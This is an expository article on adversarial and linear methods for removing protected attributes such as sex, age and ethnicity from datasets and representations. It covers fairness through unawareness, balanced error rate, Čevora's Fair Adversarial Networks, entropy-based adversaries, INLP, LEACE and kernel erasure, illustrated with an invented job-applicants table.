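# Removing a protected attribute from a dataset with an adversary: the limits set by non-linear relations, interactions, continuous attributes and many categories

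## What it means to remove a protected attribute from a dataset

Removing a protected attribute from a dataset means altering the other columns until nobody can predict the attribute from them better than by guessing. A protected attribute is a personal trait, such as sex, race or age, that decisions should not depend on. Employers, lenders and courts use statistical models that learn from records of past decisions. The people who made those decisions often took such traits into account, so a model can repeat that pattern. One remedy is to alter the records before training a model on them. One family of methods does this by training two models against each other: an encoder, which alters the records, and an adversary, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's output.

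In this invented example, an employer wants to train a shortlisting model on a table of 1,000 job applicants, 400 women and 600 men, and does not want the shortlist to depend on sex. The table has four ordinary columns (postcode zone, occupation, test score, years since degree) and three protected attributes (sex, age, ethnicity).

### Why deleting the column fails

The obvious move is to delete the column for sex. This goes by the name of "fairness through unawareness", and it fails because of proxies, columns that partly reveal a protected attribute. In the applicants table, occupation is a proxy for sex:

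| Occupation | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 240 | 60 |
| Engineer | 60 | 360 |
| Clerk | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

Someone who guesses that each nurse is a woman will be right 240 times out of 300. Years since degree also gives information about age, since an applicant who graduated thirty years ago is not 25. *Fair Adversarial Networks* (Čevora, 2020) gives postcodes in segregated cities and professions with a lopsided sex ratio as examples of such proxies, and adds that analysts cannot simply remove these columns along with the protected attribute, because they need them. Deleting every proxy from the applicants table might leave only the test score.

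In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how strong proxies are in real data by training classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used extract from the US census, 0.79 for age (split at 25) in a German credit dataset, and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a set of US criminal records.

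The same study also tested whether this matters for decisions. It relabelled a fifth of the women in Adult's training data who earned above $50,000 as earning below it, a crude imitation of biased record-keeping. A model without access to sex then missed high-earning women more often, and the gap between the sexes in the share of high earners correctly identified rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In a dataset with weaker proxies (AUC 0.68, for race), the same relabelling left the gap at 0.05. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the more convincing result is that the relabelling did less damage in Adult as the strongest proxies were removed one at a time.

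Lenders also usually remove proxies, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the lending company Upstart. Reviewers sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and remove the red ones. Sharma points to two weaknesses. A list of single variables catches simple proxies, where one column reveals the attribute, but can miss complex ones, where several columns reveal it together. Deleting a column also discards any other useful information it holds. For example, length of credit history is useful to an underwriter but is also a proxy for age. Sharma suggests that trimming its values could keep some of the signal and remove the link with age. In the applicants table, one might record every value of years since degree above 15 as 15. The column would then no longer distinguish a 60-year-old from a 45-year-old, but it would still distinguish both from recent graduates.

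Free text has the same problem, and it has no columns to inspect. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) reports that gender remained predictable from résumés after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed. A simple word-frequency model reached an AUC of 0.75 and a neural language model 0.82. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job profiles, each paired with 40 different names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered job titles. Classifiers could still reliably tell whether a résumé had been written for a man's or a woman's name, even though the qualifications were identical, because the language models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

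The highest figures come from *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), in which language models recovered ethnicity from anonymised résumés with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.925 and 0.997. But the researchers had added the clues themselves, such as spoken languages and typical hobbies. The scores therefore measure how well models can use such clues, but not how often real applicants include them.

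### Independence as the aim, prediction as the test

Call the ordinary columns of a record X, the protected attribute S and the altered record Z. The aim has two parts. Z should be independent of S, which means that knowing the altered record changes nothing about the probabilities of the attribute's values:

P(S = s | Z = z) = P(S = s), for every s and every z.

Z should also stay as close as possible to X. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) formulates this as finding the altered records with the smallest average distance from the originals, among all those that are independent of the attribute. Without the closeness requirement, the task is trivial, because an encoder could replace all 1,000 applicants with the same record. The resulting table would be perfectly independent of the attribute but useless.

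A dataset of 1,000 rows is too small to check independence directly. Four columns allow far more combinations of values than there are applicants, so most combinations occur once or never. Prediction gives an indirect test, because if some function of Z predicts sex better than chance, Z and S are not independent.

That needs a measure of "better than chance", and plain accuracy is a poor one. In a table with 950 men and 50 women, a program that answers "man" every time is right 95% of the time and has learned nothing. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, therefore use the balanced error rate (BER), which averages the error rates of the two groups. For a predictor f,

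BER(f) = ½ × [P(f answers "man" | woman) + P(f answers "woman" | man)].

In the original applicants table, the rule "nurses are women, everyone else is a man" mislabels 160 of the 400 women (0.40) and 60 of the 600 men (0.10), so its BER is 0.25. No rule based on occupation alone has a lower BER. A program that always predicts "man" mislabels every woman and no men, so its BER is 0.5, the chance level, whatever the proportions of the groups.

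For an attribute with two values, the test can in principle also establish independence. If no function can predict sex from the altered records with a balanced error rate below 0.5, the records of women and men have the same distribution and are therefore independent of sex. In practice one tries only a few classifiers, and their failure is evidence of independence but not proof. Feldman and colleagues sensibly conclude that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive.

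They also tie BER to a legal standard. Under the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is four-fifths of another's or less. Suppose an employer selects a share β of the women and, exactly at the limit, 1.25β of the men. If we treat the decision as a prediction of sex, with "selected" meaning "man", it is wrong for β of the women and 1 − 1.25β of the men, so its BER is ½ − β/8. With β at 40%, that is 0.45. If no predictor of sex can achieve a BER of 0.45 or lower, then no rule that selects 40% of the women can break the 80% rule, whatever model the employer uses. In the applicants table, occupation predicts sex with a BER of 0.25, and shortlisting everyone but the nurses would break the rule, because it would select 40% of the women and 90% of the men.

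The guarantee weakens when few women are selected. At β = 4%, the threshold is 0.495, which is too close to guessing to tell apart with a table of 1,000 people.

### What independence guarantees

Demographic parity is the condition that a model's outputs are independent of the protected attribute; for a shortlist, the same share of women and of men get on it. If Z is independent of S, every model that sees only Z satisfies it. The argument, which Johndrow and Lum give in a few lines, goes as follows. Let Ŷ be the model's output. Since the model sees nothing but Z,

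P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = Σ P(Ŷ = y | Z = z) × P(Z = z | S = s),

where the sum runs over all altered records z. Independence lets one replace P(Z = z | S = s) with P(Z = z). The right-hand side then no longer contains s, so the output has the same distribution in every group.

The proof holds whatever the model predicts and however it works, which is the main attraction of cleaning the data instead of the model. It does require that the model use only Z, so the guarantee no longer holds if an analyst later merges the original postcodes back in. It also requires the whole record to be independent of S, not just each column taken alone.

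Real encoders achieve independence only approximately, and the guarantee weakens gradually as they fall short of it. Any yes-or-no decision can be treated as a guess about sex, so the gap between the groups' selection rates cannot exceed 1 − 2 × BER, where BER is that of the best possible predictor. For the raw occupation column, this limit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the gap between 90% and 40% in the shortlist without nurses. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, prove a bound of this kind for the best predictor within a given class of models. Their bound covers only decision rules from the same class, so a weak adversary's failure to predict sex does not guarantee a small gap for a stronger model used later.

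Making Z independent of S means choosing demographic parity for every later use of the data. The proof therefore seems to contradict Čevora, who presents the removal of information as a way to avoid choosing among the rival mathematical definitions of fairness. Johndrow and Lum choose demographic parity openly, and defend it for their own case by arguing that re-arrest, the outcome they predict, is itself a racially biased measure of re-offending.

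### Altered dataset, representation or model

Methods with similar names return different kinds of output. Čevora's method and Feldman and colleagues' method both return a dataset with the same columns but changed values, which the employer's analysts can load into the software they already use.

Edwards and Storkey's main method returns a representation, a list of numbers for each applicant that need not look like the original columns. The parity proof applies just as well, and one party can do the cleaning while another builds the models. But nobody can point to the number that stands for the test score, which matters where an employer has to explain a rejection. (With a different setting their encoder also produces altered data; they used it to erase text from images.)

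Other methods return only a model. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor alongside an adversary that tries to recover the protected attribute, so that the trained predictor reveals little about it. The applicants table is unchanged, so the next model trained on it gets no protection. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use the common labels "pre-processing" for methods that work on the data and "in-processing" for those that work on the model during training.

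Making a model's single output score independent of age is much easier than making a whole record independent of it, because a record contains many more values that can reveal age. Success with a model is therefore weak evidence that the same technique will remove a protected attribute from a dataset.

### Čevora's list of shortcomings

Čevora proposed a new method because the existing ones had several limitations. Most of them, he wrote, assume that the protected attribute relates linearly to the other columns, which it certainly does not. A column that seems unrelated to the attribute may still reveal it through an interaction with another column. None of the methods could handle continuous characteristics such as age, and even attributes with several categories caused significant trouble.

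This is a good description of the problems but not a good survey of the field in 2020. For these limits, Čevora cites only a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. His 19 references include Feldman and colleagues but none of the earlier work that used adversaries for fairness. Edwards and Storkey had trained a deep neural network as the adversary five years earlier, and such a network isn't limited to linear relations.

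The claim about continuous attributes is the weakest. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum and Johndrow, 2016) had already described a method that returns an altered dataset, adjusts the columns jointly and allows the protected attribute to be continuous. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) presented an adversary for continuous attributes, mainly for particle physics, and Grari and colleagues built one in 2019 for traits such as age.

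Still, Čevora was partly right. Louppe et al. and Grari et al. constrain a model and do not change the data. Lum and Johndrow do change the data, but they described the continuous case without demonstrating it, since the attribute they removed in their application was race. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) lists continuous attributes, and those with many values, as future work. An analyst in 2020 who wanted to use an adversary to remove age from a table therefore had little earlier work to follow.

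Once it is clear how an encoder and an adversary train together, Čevora's order is a workable one for discussing the problems. It starts with non-linear relations, then moves to interactions, age, which can be cut into bands or treated as a number, and finally attributes with many categories. Two separate questions are whether a removal has worked, which requires training a fresh model on the finished output, and what is lost in the removal.

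## How the encoder and the adversary are trained

The encoder and the adversary are usually neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes each network's weights in small steps to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The adversary's loss is lower when it predicts the protected attribute well. The encoder's loss is lower when the adversary predicts badly and when the altered records stay close to the originals.

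### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the employer wants to remove sex from the applicants table. The employer must first convert the records to numbers. The test score can be scaled to between 0 and 1, and occupation can be represented by three columns, with a 1 for the applicant's occupation and a 0 for the other two. The encoder takes these numbers and returns new ones. If the goal is an altered dataset, the new numbers must fill the same columns. The usual network for this is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

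The reconstruction loss measures how much the values have changed. A common choice is the squared difference, summed over the columns and averaged over the applicants.

The adversary receives the altered record and returns a probability that the applicant is a woman. Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the applicant's true sex, averaged over the applicants. An adversary that returns 40% for every applicant has a loss of 0.673. With the original occupation column, the best possible adversary returns 80% for nurses, 14% for engineers and 36% for clerks, and its loss is 0.505. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest loss any adversary can reach is the conditional entropy H(S | Z), the uncertainty about S that remains once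 Z is known. Here that equals 0.673 only if Z and S are independent, so to make them independent the encoder has to raise the best adversary's loss from 0.505 to 0.673.

In its simplest form, the encoder's loss is

L = (reconstruction loss) − β × (adversary's loss),

where the weight β sets the price of leakage. Three things an encoder could do to the occupation columns show its effect:

| Change to occupation | Reconstruction loss | Best adversary's loss |
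| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.505 |
| Nurses and engineers get the same values | 0.350 | 0.672 |
| All three occupations get the same values | 0.655 | 0.673 |

When β is below about 2.1, the first option has the lowest total, and the encoder leaves the data unchanged. Between about 2.1 and 200, the second option, merging nurses and engineers, has the lowest total. The merged group is 42% women, close to the 40% in the whole table, so merging removes nearly all the leakage and still keeps clerks separate. Erasing occupation altogether has the lowest total only when β is above about 200.

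Only the current adversary's loss is known during training, not the best adversary's. Training therefore alternates between updating the adversary for one or more steps with the encoder fixed and updating the encoder with the adversary fixed.

The least settled part of training is when to stop. Ordinary training can stop once the loss no longer falls, but here progress by one network raises the other's loss, so a flat curve may only mean that the two are evenly matched. Edwards and Storkey's published algorithm runs until a deadline. Čevora calls the correct stopping time unclear.

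### Edwards and Storkey's objective

Edwards and Storkey add a third term, for a task that the representation should serve. Writing Z for the encoder's output and Y for the outcome to predict (say, whether an applicant did well in the job), their loss is

L = α × C(X, Z) + β × D(S, Z) + γ × E(Y, Z).

C is the squared error of a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the original record from Z. D is minus the adversary's cross-entropy, so it is high when the adversary does well. E is the cross-entropy of a predictor network that estimates Y from Z. The encoder, decoder and predictor share one set of weights θ, the adversary has its own weights φ, and the aim is

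min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ).

This is a minimax problem, in which the goal is to find the encoder that does best against its worst-case adversary. An employer with no particular task in mind sets γ to zero. An employer who has a single task and will never reuse the representation can set α to zero.

The adversary's input determines which output is safe to release. In the main method, the adversary takes Z as input, so the representation is protected. In the experiment on erasing text from photographs, the adversary took the reconstructed image instead, so the altered data itself was protected. Training the adversary on Z also protects the decoder's output, provided the decoder uses only Z, because the protection applies to any model whose only input is Z.

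For the fairness experiments, Edwards and Storkey fixed α at 0.05 and drew 100 random settings of the other weights and the network sizes, with β between 0 and 50 and γ between 0 and 10. They then picked the setting with the best balance of accuracy and parity on held-out data. On Adult, this gave a better balance than an earlier method based on clustering, whatever relative weight they gave the two. Raising β relative to γ narrowed the gap in selection rates between women and men, until further increases made little difference. Edwards and Storkey do not prove that the alternating updates converge, but they note that a solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of the updates.

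### An adversary that receives only predictions

Zhang and colleagues' method returns only a predictor. For demographic parity, its adversary receives only the prediction, not the record itself. For equality of odds, which requires a model's error rates to be the same in every group, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so it can improve only by using what the prediction reveals about the protected attribute beyond what the outcome already reveals.

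Their update rule is more careful than a weighted sum. Let g_P be the gradient of the predictor's loss (the direction in which a small change of the predictor's weights raises that loss fastest) and g_A the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The predictor moves against

g_P − proj(g_P onto g_A) − α × g_A.

The last term increases the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of g_P that lies along g_A, because a step that improves the predictions could otherwise also improve the adversary's predictions.

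On the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues used an adversary to seek equality of odds between the sexes when predicting whether income exceeds $50,000. Without the adversary, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of low-earning women and 9.2% of low-earning men. With it, the rates were 6.5% and 7.0%. The share of high earners the model missed stayed at about 45% for women but rose from 37% to 43% for men, so this gap narrowed largely because the model did worse on men. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

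They also prove that if both networks converge, the adversary gains nothing from the predictions. The proof assumes loss functions of a convenient shape, which they concede neural networks mostly do not have. Their first runs got stuck. It helped to let α grow with the square root of the number of training steps while reducing the predictor's step size. They call the training "often touchy", since wrong settings make it diverge quickly. They had these difficulties with a network that predicts a single output, not a whole record.

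### Fair Adversarial Networks

Čevora's method does return a dataset. An autoencoder rewrites each record, and an adversary, which he names the Racist Network whatever the attribute, predicts the protected attribute from the rewritten record. Each round updates the autoencoder once, passes the data through it, and updates the adversary k times. The autoencoder minimises

L = MSE(y, x) + c × D̂ + R,

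where MSE is the mean squared difference between the altered record y and the original x, c is the weight, and R stands for extra terms that keep the output well-behaved.

What sets the method apart is D̂. Čevora distinguishes the adversary's current performance, D, from the performance it would reach after full training on the current data, D̄. Only D̄ measures how much the data reveal, because a low D may just mean that the adversary has not caught up with the latest change. But computing D̄ would require training an adversary to the end after every step of the autoencoder. D̂ is an estimate of D̄ from a single pass through the network. (D̂ has to stand for the adversary's success here. Read as a cross-entropy, the formula would make the autoencoder help the adversary.)

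He explains the problem clearly and reports a result, but does not disclose how to compute D̂. That method, the extra terms and the mechanism that stabilises training are trade secrets of his company, illumr. He says that others can replicate a result "on a one-off basis" with standard methods and heavy tuning, but he also writes that his success crucially relies on the estimate.

The test covered five datasets:

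| Dataset | What it describes | Attribute removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absenteeism at Work | employees of a Brazilian courier company | age |
| New York schools | schools | Black or Hispanic majority |
| Heart Disease | patients | sex |
| COMPAS | people with criminal records in Florida | race |
| Communities and Crime | US communities | Black majority |

To measure D̄, Čevora trained new attackers with one hidden layer of units between input and output, as wide as the dataset. He used three random starting points and 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), and kept the best score on validation data. In all five cases, the curves fall to the level reached by always guessing the largest category, and the distortion of the data also declines.

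Training the attacker for 10,000 epochs with three restarts is a more serious check than reading off the adversary's own loss, but it has two weaknesses. The attacker has the same modest design as the adversary, so the check is little evidence about stronger ones. Its score is also the share of correct predictions, which can be no better than guessing when the data still reveal the protected attribute. For example, the engineers and clerks in the applicants table include 160 women and 540 men. Men are the majority in both occupations, so no rule based on occupation beats always answering "man", which is right 77% of the time. But 36% of the clerks are women, compared with 14% of the engineers, so the rule "clerks are women, engineers are men" has a balanced error rate of 0.35, well below the 0.5 of guessing.

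The scoring also weakens the claim about age. A share of correct predictions makes sense for categories, but a prediction of 41 for someone aged 42 is nearly right. Čevora notes in a footnote that cross-entropy suits only classifiers and that predicting a number needs a different objective, but he does not report one. The absenteeism test may show that age categories became hard to guess, but it does not show that a continuous attribute was removed.

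Adversarial training can diverge after a period of good results, so Čevora adds a "ratchet" that always keeps the network state with the lowest autoencoder loss so far. This is sensible with a good estimate of D̄, but risky for someone who has to replace the secret D̂ with the ordinary D, because the recorded loss is lowest when the adversary is most out of date. A safer version would save several states and choose among them by training a new attacker on each.

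### When the adversary lags behind

An encoder can raise the current adversary's loss without removing any information. Suppose the adversary predicts "woman" when the value in the nurse column is above 0.5. The encoder changes that value from 1 to 0.4 for nurses, and from 0 to 0.1 for everyone else. The adversary then predicts "man" for all 1,000 applicants, and the encoder's loss drops. But a new adversary can identify every nurse again with a threshold of 0.25, so the adversary's lowest possible loss is still 0.505.

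If the adversary then learns the new threshold, the encoder can move the values once more, and this may repeat indefinitely. Roy and Boddeti (2019) show this in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, using a model with one weight each for the encoder, adversary and predictor. When the predictor's weight is held at zero, the encoder's and adversary's weights circle the solution and never reach it.

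The simplest remedy is to train the adversary for longer. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) first train the encoder and predictor without an adversary, then freeze the encoder and train the adversary alone. After that, the encoder and predictor alternate with the adversary, each side training for several epochs at a time. They compared this with updating everything at once, on handwritten digits from 30 people whose identity was the attribute to hide. Simultaneous updates produced either very light or very heavy anonymisation, more or less at random, with little in between. Alternating made the intermediate levels reachable.

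Training the adversary for longer does not always help. Edwards and Storkey warn that a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients, because small changes to the encoder's output barely affect the adversary's predictions and so don't show how to update the encoder. They tried skipping the adversary's updates while its accuracy was above 90%, and the encoder's updates while the adversary's accuracy was below 60%, which sometimes improved results. These thresholds use plain accuracy, so they make sense only for groups of similar size.

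### When the adversary is always wrong

An adversary with two possible answers can fail in a way that gives everything away. If it calls every woman a man and every man a woman, its accuracy is zero, and anyone who reverses its answers knows the sex of every applicant. Zhao and colleagues build this into their measure of an adversary's advantage,

|P(answers "woman" | woman) − P(answers "woman" | man)|,

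which is 1 both for an adversary that is always right and for one that is always wrong. It is 0 only if the answers are independent of sex.

Cross-entropy favours this outcome. An adversary that gives the true sex a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. An encoder trained to maximise this loss therefore gains more from a confidently wrong adversary than from an unsure one. This failure, too, depends on an adversary that lags behind the encoder, because a fully trained adversary would reverse its answers, and its loss cannot exceed 0.673 in the applicants table.

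Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020) compared two training goals for the encoder in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*. They used points on a plane, drawn from two overlapping clouds, and the secret was which cloud a point came from. An encoder trained to make the adversary's predictions wrong moved the points of each cloud across the boundary between the clouds, where they formed new, clearly separate clusters. An encoder trained to make the adversary's predictions uncertain moved the points towards the boundary.

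That second objective comes from Roy and Boddeti. The adversary still minimises its cross-entropy, but the encoder now maximises the entropy of the adversary's answer,

H(q) = −Σ q(s) × log q(s),

where q(s) is the probability that the adversary gives to value s. Entropy is highest when all values get the same probability. The change also matters with more than two groups. Say the attribute is ethnicity with three categories, and the applicant belongs to the first. The answers (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same cross-entropy, since both give the true category 0.33, but the first still tells an observer that the second category is unlikely. Entropy separates the two. As a bonus, this part of the encoder's loss does not need the applicant's true ethnicity.

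Roy and Boddeti trained representations both ways, then trained a new attacker on each. These were its accuracies:

| Data and attribute | Encoder makes adversary wrong | Encoder makes adversary unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four artificial clusters, colour | 70% | 63% |
| German credit, sex | 80.2% | 72.7% |
| Adult, sex | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| Face photographs, direction of light | 57% | 40% |

The photographs show the clearest gain, although 40% accuracy is still well above chance for five directions of light. The Adult row shows almost nothing, because about two thirds of the people in Adult are men and both attackers do about as well as always answering "man". In a later refinement, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) concentrate the adversary's uncertainty on categories that resemble one another and report an attacker accuracy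 of 62% on Adult. Unless the test data had a different mix of sexes, that is worse than always answering "man", which suggests a poor attacker more than a representation free of information about sex.

Equal probabilities are also the wrong target when the groups differ in size. If the applicants' records were independent of sex, a well-trained adversary would output 40% for each of them, not 50%. Feutry and colleagues had already addressed this by comparing the adversary's loss with the loss the same outputs would have if the labels depended only on the groups' overall shares. They penalise the encoder for any difference, so if the adversary does worse than guessing, the encoder is trained to improve the adversary's predictions.

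The evidence for maximum-entropy training is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on Adult and on face photographs, it hid attributes well but could become unstable at a large weight and lose much accuracy on the main task. Gradient reversal was more stable. It updates both networks at once, flipping the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Feutry and colleagues, however, found that updating the networks in turn works better. The two studies used different data, networks and settings, so an analyst has little choice but to try both approaches.

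These entropy results all concern representations. The employer's case involves altered data, so the experiments by Martinsson and colleagues on photographs of faces are closer to it. They limited how much each image could change and tried to hide whether the person was smiling. At the three tightest limits, new attackers still identified this correctly about 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 69% only at the loosest limit. Adding a second network that painted in a random new expression lowered it to 54%. With a tight limit on distortion, no choice of adversary loss can remove an attribute that is spread across the whole record.

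### Several adversaries

A single adversary may also rely on one feature and miss others. In the applicants table, it might use occupation and never learn what the postcode adds. Training several adversaries from different starting points may not solve this, because they tend to learn the same thing. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) therefore adds a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' internal representations, which pushes them to use different features.

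They tested this on a model that labels tweets as happy or sad. The protected attribute was whether the tweet resembled African American or Standard American English, a stand-in for race. In the training data, most tweets in African American English were happy and most of the others were sad. The first column below gives the gap between the dialects in the true positive rate (the share of one sentiment class that the model labels correctly), in percentage points. The other two columns give how accurately a linear attacker recovered the dialect, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

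| Training | Gap | Attack on the representation | Attack on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three, kept different | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Using several adversaries that were kept different from each other narrowed the gap by a third compared with using a single one, and the results varied less from run to run. Going from three adversaries to five or eight added little. The weight also had to be chosen carefully, because a very large weight made the model more biased again in the runs with a single adversary.

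The middle column matters most to anyone who wants to release the data and not just the model's decisions, and its values hardly change. Even a linear attacker recovers the dialect from the representation about 84% of the time, whichever adversaries were used in training. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the large pretrained language model that supplied the inputs, whose weights they kept fixed, and conclude that such a model needs adversarial training too.

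## When the relation to the protected attribute is not linear

Suppose all 600 men in the applicants table score 50 on the test, while 200 of the women score 40 and the other 200 score 60. The average is 50 for both sexes, so the covariance between score and sex is zero. But the distance from 50 reveals the sex of every applicant, because it is 0 for each man and 10 for each woman. In real data the problem is milder, but it arises whenever one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

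The adversary is usually a neural network, which can learn to compute that distance and so could detect the leak. A linear model could not, because it only multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions, gives every applicant a 40% probability of being a woman when fitted to these scores, the same as it would without them.

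Linear methods remain popular because they are fast and avoid the instability of adversarial training. Most come from language processing, where researchers want to remove gender or race from a language model's representation of a text, which they call concept erasure.

### Linear removal, step by step

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

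1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute. For two groups, its weights form a single vector w, and its answer for a record x depends only on the product w·x.
2. Subtract from each record its component along w: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. Now w·x′ is zero for every record, so the classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered records, remove its direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than naming the largest group.

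Each round removes one dimension. This hardly matters in a representation with hundreds of dimensions, but a dataset with only four numeric columns would have nothing left after four rounds.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings, using 7,500 male-biased words, 7,500 female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before removal, a linear classifier distinguished the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They had expected this because INLP is designed only to block linear classifiers. They also warn that an attribute may be undetectable in a dataset as a whole but detectable within one group, such as nurses, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

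*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the groups' averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds do and changes the rest of the representation less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one step is enough. They prove that three conditions are equivalent for a categorical attribute:

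- No linear model predicts the attribute better than a constant does, under any convex loss.
- Every group has the same average record.
- Every column has zero covariance with the attribute.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average loss of the individual predictions. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, which makes one direction of the proof short. Within a group, a linear model's average loss is at least its loss on the group's average record. If all groups have the same average record, the model does no better than one that makes the same prediction for every record.

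LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling and rotating them so that the variance is the same in every direction. It then removes from each record its component along the directions that covary with the attribute, and finally undoes the whitening. As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where W does the whitening, P projects onto the directions to be removed, and W⁺ reverses W. The formula needs only averages and covariances, so there is nothing to train. For an attribute with two values it removes at most one direction, and for ethnicity with three categories at most two.

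Suppose test score and years since degree are uncorrelated and both scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so whitening changes nothing. If women average 0.3 more than men on the score and 0.4 more on years, the direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8). An applicant with a score of 1 and years of 0 has a component of 0.6 along this direction, and LEACE moves that applicant to (0.64, −0.48). The altered dataset keeps the same columns, but the change to a value in one column now depends on the applicant's values in the others.

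### Where the linear guarantee stops

Applied to the test scores of 40, 50 and 60, LEACE does nothing at all, because the averages are already equal. INLP does nothing either, since a logistic regression finds no direction to remove. (If the women averaged 51 instead of 50, LEACE would go to the other extreme. A single column has only one direction, so every applicant would get the overall average.)

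A non-linear model can still compute the distance from 50. A linear model can also still identify some of the women, because the guarantee covers convex losses and the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. The rule "above 55 means woman" needs only one weight and a cut-off, and it is right for all 600 men and 200 of the 400 women. It therefore classifies 80% of the applicants correctly, compared with 60% for always answering "man", and has a balanced error rate of 0.25.

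If the employer shortlists everyone who scores above 55, it selects half of the women and none of the men. After LEACE, a linear score has the same average in both groups, but the shares above a cut-off can still differ.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when group averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative by AUC, which depends only on how the score ranks people. Suppose all men score 50, while 300 women score 52 and 100 score 44. The women's average is also 50, but a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man three times out of four, so the AUC is 0.75.

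One way to go beyond linear models is to keep INLP's loop and replace its linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network in each round, then moves every record along the gradient of the network's output until it reaches the boundary between the groups in a local linear approximation of the network. This can handle curved relations, but only those the network has learned. As with an adversary, a different network may still be able to predict the protected attribute afterwards.

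### Linear removal in a kernel space

Another idea is to add non-linear columns, such as the square of the test score, and then apply linear removal to the longer record. A kernel adds such columns implicitly. It is a function that measures how similar two records are, and it equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which can be very long or even infinite.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents a linear method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), and a kernel version, kSAL. SAL computes the covariance between each column and the attribute, uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions with the largest covariance, and removes them. On word embeddings it took 0.03 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for INLP. Non-linear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions. kSAL applies the same procedure to the kernel's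 feature vectors.

The test scores show what goes wrong. Let u = (score − 50)/10, so that u is 0 for men and −1 or 1 for women. The polynomial kernel of degree 2 is

k(u, u′) = (1 + uu′)² = 1 + 2uu′ + u²u′²,

which corresponds to the feature vector (1, √2·u, u²). The average of u² is 0 for men and 1 for women, so removal in this space finds the leak and deletes the third feature. The second feature has the same average in both groups, so it stays. But the second feature is just the test score in other units, and anyone who squares it recovers the sex of every applicant.

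*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes this argument in general form against kSAL and a similar method, kernelised concept erasure. Both protect against linear attackers in the kernel's feature space, but not against attackers who apply another non-linear function in that space. Zero covariance would imply independence only if the feature vectors had a roughly Gaussian distribution.

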